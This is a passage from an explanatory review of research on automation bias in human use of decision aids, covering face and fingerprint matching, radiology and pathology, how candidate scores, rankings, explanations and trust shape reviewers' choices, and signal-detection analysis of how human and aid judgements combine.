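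The examiners had good reason to favour the top of the list, because the software normally puts its best candidate there. Dror and Wertheim had changed this without telling them. Their results therefore show that examiners use the order as evidence, but not that examiners would do better without it. Some fingerprint specialists have proposed shuffling the candidates and hiding the scores. If the examiner compares every print carefully, the only drawback is the extra time. An examiner who has to hurry would lose useful information along with the bias, and Dror and Wertheim found the effect of position mainly in quick comparisons.

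### Scores and case details beside each face

Some search systems also show personal details next to each candidate, such as a criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of scores and personal details. They showed 149 people two surveillance-camera photographs of suspects, each with three candidates. The aid was simulated, and none of the candidates was the suspect.

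For one suspect, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face scored 98 as the most similar to the suspect (4.21 on a seven-point scale), followed by those scored 90 (3.58) and 84 (3.20). But the scores made no difference to whom they accused. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84.

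For the other suspect, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers again assigned these details at random. Among the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions, 26.2% the man who had been in prison, and 22.6% the Coast Guard veteran.

Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both kinds of information interfered with identification, but their results don't fully support this for the scores. Even the shift in the ratings may not be due to the scores, because the score of 98 always belonged to the first face on the page and people may have been responding to its position. All three scores were also high, so people may have read each of them as a match. The result for criminal records is stronger, but the two tasks also differed in the race of the faces, which were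 all White in the first and all Black in the second, and most of the participants were White. Attention was also poor, and only 21 people made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read.

The screen for comparing faces should leave out details such as a candidate's criminal record or time in prison, which the detective can weigh afterwards. Being in prison on the day of the crime rules a candidate out as the robber, but it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. If the reviewer lets a criminal record influence the comparison, and the detective then adds the same record to the reviewer's verdict, the record counts twice.

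### Fifty faces in three layouts

Stewart and Kukucka also recommend showing candidates one at a time, so that reviewers don't simply pick the closest match among them. They base this on research with eyewitnesses. An experiment on the system used by the Italian police suggests the opposite.

That system, SARI, searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. Officers can view four or eight faces at a time, and some have instructions to disregard the percentages. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested a reproduction of the system on 180 people without special training. In each of ten trials, participants studied a target face for five seconds and then searched for it in a list of 50 faces ranked by a real face-recognition algorithm. Five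 of the ten lists contained the target.

The researchers divided people into nine groups of 20. One third saw many faces at once, one third four at a time, and one third one per screen. Within each layout, one group saw no percentages, one saw them, and one saw them but was told to ignore them. In the table, the first figure is the share of right answers across all lists, and the second is how often people picked someone from a list that did not contain the target.

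| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, "ignore them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many at once | 65% / 31% | 65% / 30% | 73% / 22% |
| Four at a time | 63% / 39% | 51% / 41% | 55% / 46% |
| One at a time | 65% / 24% | 58% / 44% | 48% / 52% |

Averaged over the columns, people who saw many faces at once were right on 67% of lists, compared with 56% for people who saw four at a time and 57% for people who saw one at a time (after an adjustment for age). Those differences were statistically significant. Showing the percentages had no significant effect on average.

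The first column complicates the paper's recommendation of the many-at-once layout. Without percentages, the three layouts were equally accurate, so the layout's advantage comes entirely from the groups that saw percentages. In the one-at-a-time layout, wrong picks from lists without the target rose from 24% without percentages to 44% and 52% with them. The rise from 24% to 52% is four times its standard error, but it is the most striking of many possible comparisons among nine small groups, and the test of whether the effect of percentages depended on the layout was not significant (p = 0.08). Still, it would be unwise to conclude from this experiment that percentages are harmless.

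One possible explanation is that a person who sees a single face with a high percentage has nothing to compare the number with. In a grid, they can see that several strangers have high percentages too. Naser and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Everyone could click on a face to see it next to the target. In the one-at-a-time layout, people told to ignore the percentages did this about 47 times over the ten lists, compared with 27 times in the other two groups. The extra checking didn't make them more accurate. Across all groups, people who made more comparisons did slightly worse, but this may only be because people who found the task difficult clicked more.

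The setting differed from police work in ways that could affect the comparison of layouts. People had to remember the target unless they clicked to see it again, whereas an officer has the suspect's photograph at hand. The experimenter stopped each search after three and a half minutes, or about four seconds per face, which may have put people who had to open 50 separate screens at a disadvantage. The paper also describes the many-at-once layout as eight faces in one place and as six faces, in two rows of three, in another, so an agency that wanted to copy this layout, the best one, could not be certain which version to use.

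In these experiments, the score helped people judging a single pair more than people searching a list. That makes sense because the order of a list already gives much of the same information as the scores. Unlike the order, a score could in principle show whether the first face is a good match or only the least bad of 50 strangers, but Naser's volunteers picked no fewer strangers when they had the percentages.

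### Highlighted regions and other explanations

An aid can also display something meant to explain its recommendation, often a heat map that colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. On a scan, the map can add useful information by showing a doctor a spot they had overlooked. It adds less when the task is to compare two faces, because both are already in full view. A map that highlights the eyes and mouth shows which features contributed most to the score, but it may look much the same whether the match is right or wrong.

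A written explanation can even be misleading. Stewart and Kukucka's mock screen listed the facial features that the program had supposedly compared. Modern networks don't compare faces feature by feature, so such a list would give reviewers a false idea of how the software reached its score. All three candidates for the suspect had a list, so the experiment can't show whether the list made people more trusting.

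The earlier evidence on explanations gives little reason to expect heat maps to help much. The plain-language explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Highlighted words may have helped Schemmer's volunteers a little, but they were reading hotel reviews, where a reader can check whether a highlighted phrase sounds fake. None of the face and fingerprint experiments in this section compared displays with and without a heat map, so an agency offered heat maps should run that comparison itself and measure switch rates separately for right and wrong recommendations.

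## Who should do the checking: expertise, trust and practice

In White's experiment with candidate lists, passport officers who reviewed such lists at work did about as well as untrained people, while specialist examiners did much better. Comparing faces for a living is therefore a poor indicator of skill at it.

*Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) cites similar evidence from Weatherford and colleagues, who found that people who had screened ID cards for at least a year were just as prone to miss rare mismatches as people who had never done the job. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) describes face-matching ability as rather resistant to training.

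Forensic facial examiners are the main exception. They compare faces slowly and in detail, whereas reviewers check many faces quickly. Examiners do better than untrained people on tests, and they also seem more cautious. When Norell and colleagues compared them with students, the students were more prone to false matches, and the examiners gave cautious answers when the images were poor. Training may explain these differences, or people who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners.

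Asking staff how good they are at matching faces is no substitute for testing them. Carragher and colleagues had 160 people rate their confidence in their own face matching before a test, and the ratings hardly correlated with their scores (0.12).

### Professionals and unreliable labels

Someone who is good at matching faces may still follow a wrong recommendation. Ng tested this with 28 professionals, most of them forensic examiners, and 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces and rated their confidence. They then saw a label, "same" or "different", rated their trust in it from 0 to 100, and answered again. The labels were simulated and wrong on 20 of the 40 pairs. People knew only that the system's reliability was unknown.

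| | Right answers, right label | Right answers, wrong label | Trust in right labels | Trust in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55 | 35 |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% | 72 | 52 |

The professionals were clearly more accurate than the novices when the label was right. When it was wrong, their lead shrank to less than four points, a difference that could be due to chance. Professionals' accuracy was 24 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, compared with 19 points for novices, so these results show no sign that expertise protected them from wrong labels. Sensitivity (d') followed the same pattern, at 2.93 with right labels and 1.21 with wrong ones for professionals, and 2.23 and 0.99 for novices.

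Both groups trusted the wrong labels about 20 points less than the right ones, although nobody told them which were which. They evidently noticed that something was wrong, yet they still followed some of the wrong labels. Ng suggests that people were reluctant to reject the aid altogether. Another possibility is that the averages combine pairs where the error was obvious, so people distrusted the label and ignored it, with pairs where they couldn't see the error, so they trusted the label and followed it.

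Professionals changed their answers less often than novices overall. They also trusted the labels less, even though they scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about trusting technology. The questionnaire predicted trust in the labels among novices but not among professionals, so an agency could not use it to identify examiners who are likely to over-rely on an aid.

No agency would install an aid that is wrong half the time. If the labels had been wrong on only 5% of pairs and people had behaved the same way, professionals would have been right on 94.2% of pairs and novices on 86.5%. Nearly all of that gap would come from pairs with a correct label. With an aid this accurate, the case for employing professionals rests much more on their skill with faces than on their ability to catch the aid's errors.

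### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experience seems to offer more protection in medical imaging, though how much varies between studies. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A simulated aid suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the aid, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

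| Radiologists' experience | Right answers, right suggestion | Right answers, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was incorrect, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

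These figures don't show how many of the errors the aid caused. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare the results with readings made without the aid. Some of the mammograms may have been hard to classify with or without a suggestion, and inexperienced radiologists may have been worse at reading them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an aid that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and once without it. On some scans, the aid marked a harmless variation in anatomy, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Readers at each level of experience made 30 readings of those scans with the aid and 30 without it. The table shows how often they rated these scans as unremarkable.

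| Readers' experience | Without the aid | With a false alarm from the aid |
|---|---|---|
| little | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| moderate | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| extensive | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the aid, the groups were equally good at recognising that these scans were harmless, so the difference came from how they responded to the aid. But there were only nine readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could have shifted a group's result a good deal.

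The most experienced readers ignored false alarms in this study but followed many wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. The type of advice may explain the difference. A reader can inspect a marked artery and see that it is harmless, but a suggested BI-RADS category doesn't point to anything the reader can check.

An aid that misses a disease gives the reader nothing to check either. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the aid had missed them. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The face experiments of Fysh and Bindemann and of Howard's team gave little support to the idea that labels stop people from looking. The mammography study supports it more, perhaps because readers have to decide where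 to search a large image, while two faces on a screen are hard to overlook.

### Pathologists against the clock

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) counted how often a real aid misled 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years in the field. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images with and without the aid. Direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

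In 67 of 560 aided estimates, an expert's estimate moved across the 25% line to the aid's side. These changes corrected a wrong first answer 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. By this count, the aid did slightly more harm than good, but it also reduced the average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Both results are possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of the line. For example, if a sample contains 30% tumour cells and a pathologist changes an estimate of 50% to 22%, the new estimate is much more accurate but wrongly suggests that the sample is unfit for sequencing.

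The 38 reversals are 7% of all aided estimates. They are a larger share of the wrong recommendations, because the aid was on the right side of the line for many images. But some estimates would have crossed the line even without advice, and the number is unknown because nobody repeated the task unaided.

Experts made half of their estimates in each round under a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 19 times in 280 with the countdown, and just as often without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors worse, because the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better that experts moved further towards the aid's number overall under time pressure. Their average weight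 of advice, in the researchers' variant of the measure, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) to see who relied on the aid most. They divided the experts into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Each step up in experience was associated with a fall of 0.06 in the measure of reliance, or 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. However, the lowest band had only two people.

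The analysis didn't separate good recommendations from bad ones when it compared levels of experience, so by relying less on the aid, the veterans may have missed useful corrections as well as avoided errors. Ng mentions a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which an aid improved the performance of novices, but not of professionals, when they looked for weapons in X-ray images of hand luggage.

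Experts can also fail to notice an error that resembles their own. Another analysis by Rosbach and colleagues covered only cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong. The aid's number had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate if it was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, compared with 0.43 if it was further away. The real difference is probably smaller, because the researchers left out nearby cases in which the expert's final estimate was close to the truth or wrong in the opposite direction from the first, but kept those opposite-direction cases when the aid's number was far away.

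### Trust in the aid and confidence in oneself

Trust varies between people with the same job and the same skill. Carragher and colleagues tested what difference this makes by giving their 160 volunteers 40 pairs of faces to judge alone and another 40 with a simulated aid's answer shown below each pair. The volunteers knew the aid was right on 95% of pairs. It gave a real network's answers except on two pairs, one of the same person and one of different people, where the researchers reversed the network's answer. The network had also made two mistakes of its own, so the aid was wrong on four of the 80 pairs, and each volunteer saw two of these errors.

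The labels raised average accuracy from 82.2% to 91.3%. Before seeing them, volunteers rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability, each from 0 to 10. The more their trust exceeded their confidence, the larger the share of their possible improvement they tended to achieve (a correlation of 0.32). The median share was 60% for people who thought the aid was better than they were and 22% for the 25 who thought themselves better, though the two groups had been about equally accurate without help.

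The 130 people who said they trusted the aid improved by a median of 10 points, and the 30 who didn't by 6.25. But those who trusted it were worse at catching its errors. On the pairs the aid got wrong, both groups were right about 78% of the time without labels. When they saw the wrong label, those who trusted the aid were right 53% of the time and those who didn't 67%.

This trait would lower accuracy with a poor aid. A person who accepts every label has the same accuracy as the aid, so someone who is right 82% of the time alone would gain 13 percentage points from an aid that is 95% accurate and lose 22 with one that is 60% accurate.

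The two groups' results give a rough idea of where trust stops paying. When the label was wrong, trust cost about 13.5 points. The aid was wrong on only 5% of pairs, so this lowered overall accuracy by about 0.7 points. For the trusting group still to improve by 3.75 points more, trust must have been worth about 4.7 points on pairs with a right label (4.45 / 0.95). If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, trust would raise accuracy only if

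q × 4.7 > (1 − q) × 13.5

where q is the chance that the aid is right. This gives a break-even accuracy of about 74%. The estimate is crude, because it mixes medians with averages and relies on only 30 people who distrusted the aid.

An employer might prefer to look for people who accept an aid's correct recommendations and catch its wrong ones. Fifteen of the 160 volunteers got every aided pair right. Carragher and colleagues found that people who did at least as well as the aid tended to be good at matching faces without help, and that those who trusted the aid more also tended to be more accurate when using it. However, the aid made only two errors in the test, and someone who catches each error half the time will catch both one time in four. An employer would need a test with many more errors to identify the right people.

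People overruled the aid even when they knew how accurate it was. The analysis included only volunteers who remembered that the aid was 95% accurate, yet they expected to get only 81.5% of pairs right with its help. They may have planned to reject many of its answers, or they may not have applied the 95% figure to their own results.

### Planted errors and clinical use

People may respond differently to wrong advice when researchers have planted far more errors than a working aid would make. Ng and Carragher and colleagues drew their pairs from versions of the same face test, so their results allow a rough comparison. With labels of unknown reliability that were wrong half the time, Ng's novices were right on 88% of pairs with a right label and 68% of those with a wrong one. When people knew that the aid was 95% accurate, the figures were about 93% and 56%. (The 93% is worked back from the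 published averages.)

People seem to follow an aid more closely when they believe it is accurate, including when it is wrong. An experiment in which the aid makes many errors may therefore underestimate how often staff would follow a good aid's rare mistakes. The comparison between Ng's and Carragher's studies is only suggestive, because Ng's volunteers, unlike Carragher's, answered before they saw the label, and Carragher's error pairs were unusually hard for the software.

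It also matters which images the aid gets wrong. The aid in the pathology experiment made its own errors, many of them on images unlike those it was trained on, and a hospital could have the same problem when it installs software trained elsewhere. A researcher who picks errors at random will include some that are too obvious to be realistic. Readers in laboratory studies also know that no patient will suffer from a mistake, and they often lack the medical history they would have at work.

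Trials with real patients measure the overall effect of using an aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammogram screening, with two readings of each image, or to screening supported by a real aid. Radiologists using the aid found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and their image-reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with the aid.

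This result is consistent with the experiments with planted errors, because readers who follow a wrong suggestion can still find more cancers overall if the aid is usually right. The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to use an aid. It doesn't show how often radiologists followed the aid's mistakes or whether the experienced ones resisted them better, and a hospital needs that information to decide who should work with the aid.

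### What practice does to the person

Staff who use an aid every day may come to trust it more, whether or not that trust is justified. After 40 pairs with the aid, trust among Carragher and colleagues' volunteers had risen slightly, from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Of the 30 who had distrusted it, 14 now thought it had helped them, while only six of the other 130 thought it hadn't helped. Apart from three examples beforehand, nobody had told them whether the labels were right. Dietvorst's volunteers, who saw the true result after each of the model's forecasts, became less willing to rely on the model. The tasks were very different, but feedback may decide whether trust grows or shrinks with use. Many checkers get no feedback, because an impostor who passes a border check usually remains undiscovered.

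Volunteers also became a little more confident in their own ability (from 5.9 to 6.3). After working alone, they guessed that they had been right on 64% of pairs, and after working with the aid, they guessed that they would have been right on 69% without it. They may have credited themselves with some of the aid's success. Both guesses were well below their actual unaided accuracy of 82%.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing an aid's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they sometimes said the aid had pointed out something they had missed and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the aid. So a doctor may become surer of a diagnosis without looking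 at the image again.

Teaching people how such systems work may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had received training in AI.

An aid might also change how people judge images after it is removed. If it repeats the same kind of error and nobody corrects it, its users could learn the error as though it were a fact about the images. Mueller's face experiments are only weak evidence of this, because people who had never seen a label leaned towards "match" about as much as those who had seen dozens.

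The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations done without the software before their clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of such examinations afterwards.

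The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to work with or without the aid. Something else may have changed between the periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot adenomas or had merely stopped searching as hard, in which case they might recover quickly.

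Even if the aid did cause the whole fall, a clinic could still come out ahead. In two randomised trials of such aids, detection rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Take the smaller gain, 8.8 points, and set it against a loss of 6 points whenever a doctor works without the aid. If a clinic uses the aid in a share u of its examinations, it finds more adenomas overall when

u × 8.8 > (1 − u) × 6

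which is true if u is more than about 41%. The figures come from different hospitals, and the calculation assumes that skill does not decline any further. Neither trial measured whether the aid prevented cancers or deaths.

When checkers give a first answer before they see the recommendation, that answer is useful as separate evidence about the image, but it becomes less reliable if their unaided skill declines. This may be less of a danger with faces than with scans. Passport officers do little better at comparing faces than people who don't do it for a living, so they may not have much acquired skill to lose. An aid could still make them look less carefully.

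## Are the person and the aid together better than the aid alone?

In most experiments so far, people were more accurate with a good aid than without one. When the aid is more accurate than they are, they can improve just by copying it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should then take part at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. Accuracy alone would justify involving a person only if the two together did better than the aid by itself.

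### Five experiments with one set of faces

Carragher and Hancock tested this in the five experiments mentioned at the start, with online volunteers in the UK in groups of 38 to 53. Volunteers first judged 84 pairs of faces without the aid, then another 84 with the aid's label on screen. A control group judged the second 84 without the label. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The faces stayed on screen until the volunteer answered, and the instructions asked volunteers to correct the aid when they thought it was wrong.

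As in Hua's experiment, the researchers took a real network's answers and reversed some of them. In all but the last experiment, they reversed the answers for the pairs with scores closest to the threshold.

| Experiment | Aid alone | People alone | People with the aid | People's d', alone and aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, label only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 1.67, 2.34 |
| 1b, label and score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.63, 2.52 |
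| 2a, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.70, 2.28 |
| 2a, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 1.51, 1.43 |
| 2b, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 1.55, 2.08 |
| 2b, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 1.57, 1.48 |
| 3, aid wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 1.58, 2.27 |
| 3, aid wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 1.67, 2.13 |

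Accuracy in every group with a good aid rose by roughly 7 to 10 points but still finished 7 to 14 points below that of the aid alone. The control groups' accuracy changed by about one point at most, so practice doesn't explain the gains. Hua later found the same shortfall in a timed experiment, and Mueller and colleagues found one even with an aid that was always right.

Volunteers in Experiment 1a knew that the aid was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the analysis left out anyone who couldn't recall this. Copying every answer the aid gave would have given them another 14 points.

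The similarity score in Experiment 1b made no significant difference, but the volunteers could have used it to identify the pairs where the aid was wrong. The aid's two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the 0.50 threshold than any of its correct recommendations. Someone who examined those two pairs carefully and followed the aid on the rest would have been right at least 97.6% of the time.

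Experiment 2 included an aid that was wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing. Volunteers in 2a were told how accurate their aid was, while those in 2b read only that it would be right on "most" trials. The poor aid had no significant effect on volunteers' accuracy in either version, and disclosing the aid's accuracy made no significant difference with either aid. People in 2b had apparently worked out that the aid was poor. Carragher and Hancock suggest that they noticed it failing on pairs they could judge easily. Such frequent errors gave them many chances to notice, so the result doesn't show that people would spot a fall in an aid's accuracy from 98% to 93%.

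In Experiment 3, each aid was wrong on eight of the 84 pairs. The first aid's errors were on the pairs that earlier volunteers had found easiest, where they were right about 96% of the time. The second aid's errors were on the hardest pairs, where they were right about 45% of the time. The researchers predicted that people would outperform the first aid by catching its obvious errors. Someone who accepted every right recommendation and judged the eight error pairs as well as the earlier volunteers had would have been right on 99.6% of pairs with the first aid and 94.7% with the second. The volunteers in the experiment scored about 83% with either aid. Wrong labels lowered their accuracy even on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones.

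### Why accuracy falls below the aid's

An average volunteer in Experiment 1a got about 14 of the 84 aided pairs wrong, while the aid got two wrong. Even if the volunteer accepted both of the aid's errors, the other 12 or so wrong answers came from rejecting correct recommendations, about one in seven of them. Accepting every correct recommendation would have raised this person's score by at least 14 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for catching both of the aid's errors.

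People accepted some of the aid's errors. When the label was wrong, accuracy fell by 5 points on pairs of the same person and 15 points on pairs of different people. These averages cover only four pairs of faces, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

Correct labels helped most on the pairs that people found hardest. The correlation between people's unaided accuracy on a pair and their gain on it was −0.70 in the aided group, compared with −0.36 in the control group. People may have deferred more when they were unsure, but hard pairs also leave more room for improvement.

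### The best possible combination

Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on how well the person and the aid can perform together. Suppose each gives two photographs a number for how alike the faces are. Each number includes random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the average numbers for same-person and different-person pairs differ by d', the sensitivity. This is d₁ for the person and d₂ for the aid. We add the two numbers with weights w₁ and w₂.

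The averages of the sum are then w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ apart. If the two random errors are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √(w₁² + w₂²). Dividing one by the other gives

joint d' = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

This is largest when each weight is proportional to the corresponding sensitivity. Setting w₁ = d₁ and w₂ = d₂ gives

joint d' = √(d₁² + d₂²)

For Experiment 1a, the limit is √(1.67² + 3.96²) = 4.30, and the volunteers reached 2.34. Equal weights would give (1.67 + 3.96)/√2 = 3.98, so the weights don't have to be exact to come close to the limit.

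Even the ideal combination of person and aid adds only a little accuracy when the aid is this good. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair and no bias towards either answer, a d' of 4.30 corresponds to 98.4% correct answers, compared with 97.6% for the aid alone. That would still remove a third of the aid's errors.

A person who sees only the aid's label cannot reach a joint d' of 4.30, because the label is the same whether the aid's score is just above the threshold or far above it. The most they can do is shift their criterion towards the label, and at the sensitivities in Experiment 1a the best possible shift gives a joint d' of about 3.99. An ideal user would override the label on about three pairs in 1,000 and catch about one in twelve of its errors. To beat a very accurate aid by more than a small margin, a person needs to know how strong its evidence is.

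Correlated errors also lower the limit. If r is the correlation between the two random errors, the formula becomes

joint d' = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)]

With r = 0.3, the limit for Experiment 1a falls from 4.30 to 3.99. At r = 0.42, which is d₁/d₂, the limit equals the aid's own 3.96, so the person's judgement adds nothing.

Faces that are difficult for people tend to be difficult for networks too. Across 383 unaided volunteers, Carragher and Hancock found that the share of people who judged a pair correctly correlated with the network's score at 0.56 for same-person pairs and −0.27 for pairs of different people. The second correlation is negative because a low score is correct for different people. These values can't be used directly in the formula, because averaging over about 190 people per pair removes most of the individual error. The correlation for a single person would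 be weaker.

### Which strategy matches what people do

If people don't combine evidence ideally, they may be using a simpler rule. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's behaviour with seven possible strategies. In three experiments with 36 to 40 people each, participants judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. A simulated aid was right 93% of the time, with a d' of 3. It showed the strength of its evidence in two experiments and only a colour in the third. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

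The aid raised people's d' by 0.54 on average. The table shows how far each strategy's predicted d' was above or below the d' people achieved, across all three experiments.

| Strategy | Predicted minus observed d' |
|---|---|
| weight both sources of evidence ideally | +1.00 |
| weight both equally | +0.92 |
| shift the criterion ideally after each label | +0.69 |
| answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
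| always let the more accurate of the two decide | +0.29 |
| in a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| in a disagreement, flip a coin | −0.27 |

The closest match is the rule of following the aid in 93% of disagreements, known as probability matching. People make the same mistake in guessing games. If a light is red on 93% of trials, they guess red about 93% of the time, although guessing red every time would win more often.

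Bartlett and McCarley nevertheless doubt that people were using this rule, because it predicts much larger shifts in criterion than they found. People's criterion moved towards the label, but only about half as far as was ideal (−0.54 and 0.60 after the two labels, compared with −1.19 and 1.19). A model in which people shift too little fitted the data about as well as one in which each person defers in a fixed share of disagreements. But the second model fitted only if that share varied between individuals from almost never to almost always, which the researchers found implausible.

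They also proposed a way to tell the two models apart. If people shift their criterion, they should override the aid more often when they are confident. If they defer in a fixed share of disagreements, their confidence should make no difference. Hua's volunteers switched far less often when they were sure of their first answer, which supports the first model.

The strength of the aid's evidence did not measurably affect accuracy in the dot experiments. This agrees with Carragher and Hancock's Experiment 1b and with a later study, Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*.

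People do even worse with faces than with dots. The next table applies the last two rules to the experiments with good aids, using each group's unaided accuracy.

| Experiment | People with the aid | Coin flip | Probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 83.5% | 86.5% | 97.1% |
| 1b | 86.6% | 86.9% | 97.1% |
| 2a | 84.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% |
| 2b | 81.2% | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| 3, easy errors | 82.9% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
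| 3, hard errors | 83.1% | 83.5% | 89.1% |

On average, people gained no more from a good aid than they would have by tossing a coin to settle every disagreement with it. Consistent with this, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same five experiments in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that performance was closest to the least efficient strategies they tested. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, also found that people used an aid inefficiently when searching images of luggage.

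However, the coin-flip rule fails for the poor aid, which was right 54.8% of the time. It predicts 64 to 65% right answers, but people scored 74 to 75%. The ideal for Experiment 2a is √(1.51² + 0.24²) = 1.53, so people had almost nothing to gain from that aid and lost little by ignoring it. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports the same pattern with aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People used the 60% aid almost ideally, but their use became highly inefficient as the aid improved. People who are reluctant to defer lose more accuracy the better the aid is, so an agency that buys better software may see only part of the improvement in its final choices.

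### Combining the answers by formula

An agency can also collect the person's answer and the aid's separately and combine them with a formula, which researchers call fusion. The person never sees the aid's recommendation, so it can't bias them, and they don't have to decide how much weight to give it.

Suppose that past results show that when the person is "fairly sure" two faces differ, the odds are 4 to 1 that they do. If the aid's score for this pair corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 for "same", the combined odds are 9/4, or 2.25 to 1 for "same", and the formula follows the aid. If the score is close to the threshold and corresponds to only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for "different", and the formula follows the person. (This assumes independent errors, and equal numbers of both kinds of pair.)

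The formula requires graded evidence from the person, the aid or both. If both give only a yes or a no, the rule for disagreements derived earlier applies, and with a good aid the formula would always give the aid's answer.

Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining the judgements of people and algorithms gave higher accuracy than either achieved alone. Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners* says that trained people did best when their partner was a computer rather than another person. The judgements were combined by calculation, so "partner" is misleading if it suggests that examiners consulted the software. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if examiners saw the algorithm's answers and made the final choice themselves.

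Combining judgments helps most when the partners work in different ways. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, published in 2023, compared forensic examiners, ten neural networks and "super-recognizers", people naturally exceptional at recognising faces. All three groups were similarly accurate, at a high level. Super-recognizers answered quickly and tended to say that two faces were the same person, while examiners worked slowly and favoured neither answer. The networks differed from both in how they judged similarity. Statistically combining judgments from the different types of expert gave very accurate results.

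In the formula for correlated errors, a weaker person improves on the aid only if r is below d₁/d₂, so the larger the gap in skill, the more independent their errors must be. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar bound for people and networks that classify images. A combination can beat both partners if the gap in their accuracy is small enough, given the correlation between their confidence levels. The model also accounts for differences in how people and software express confidence, which a simple average of ratings would ignore.

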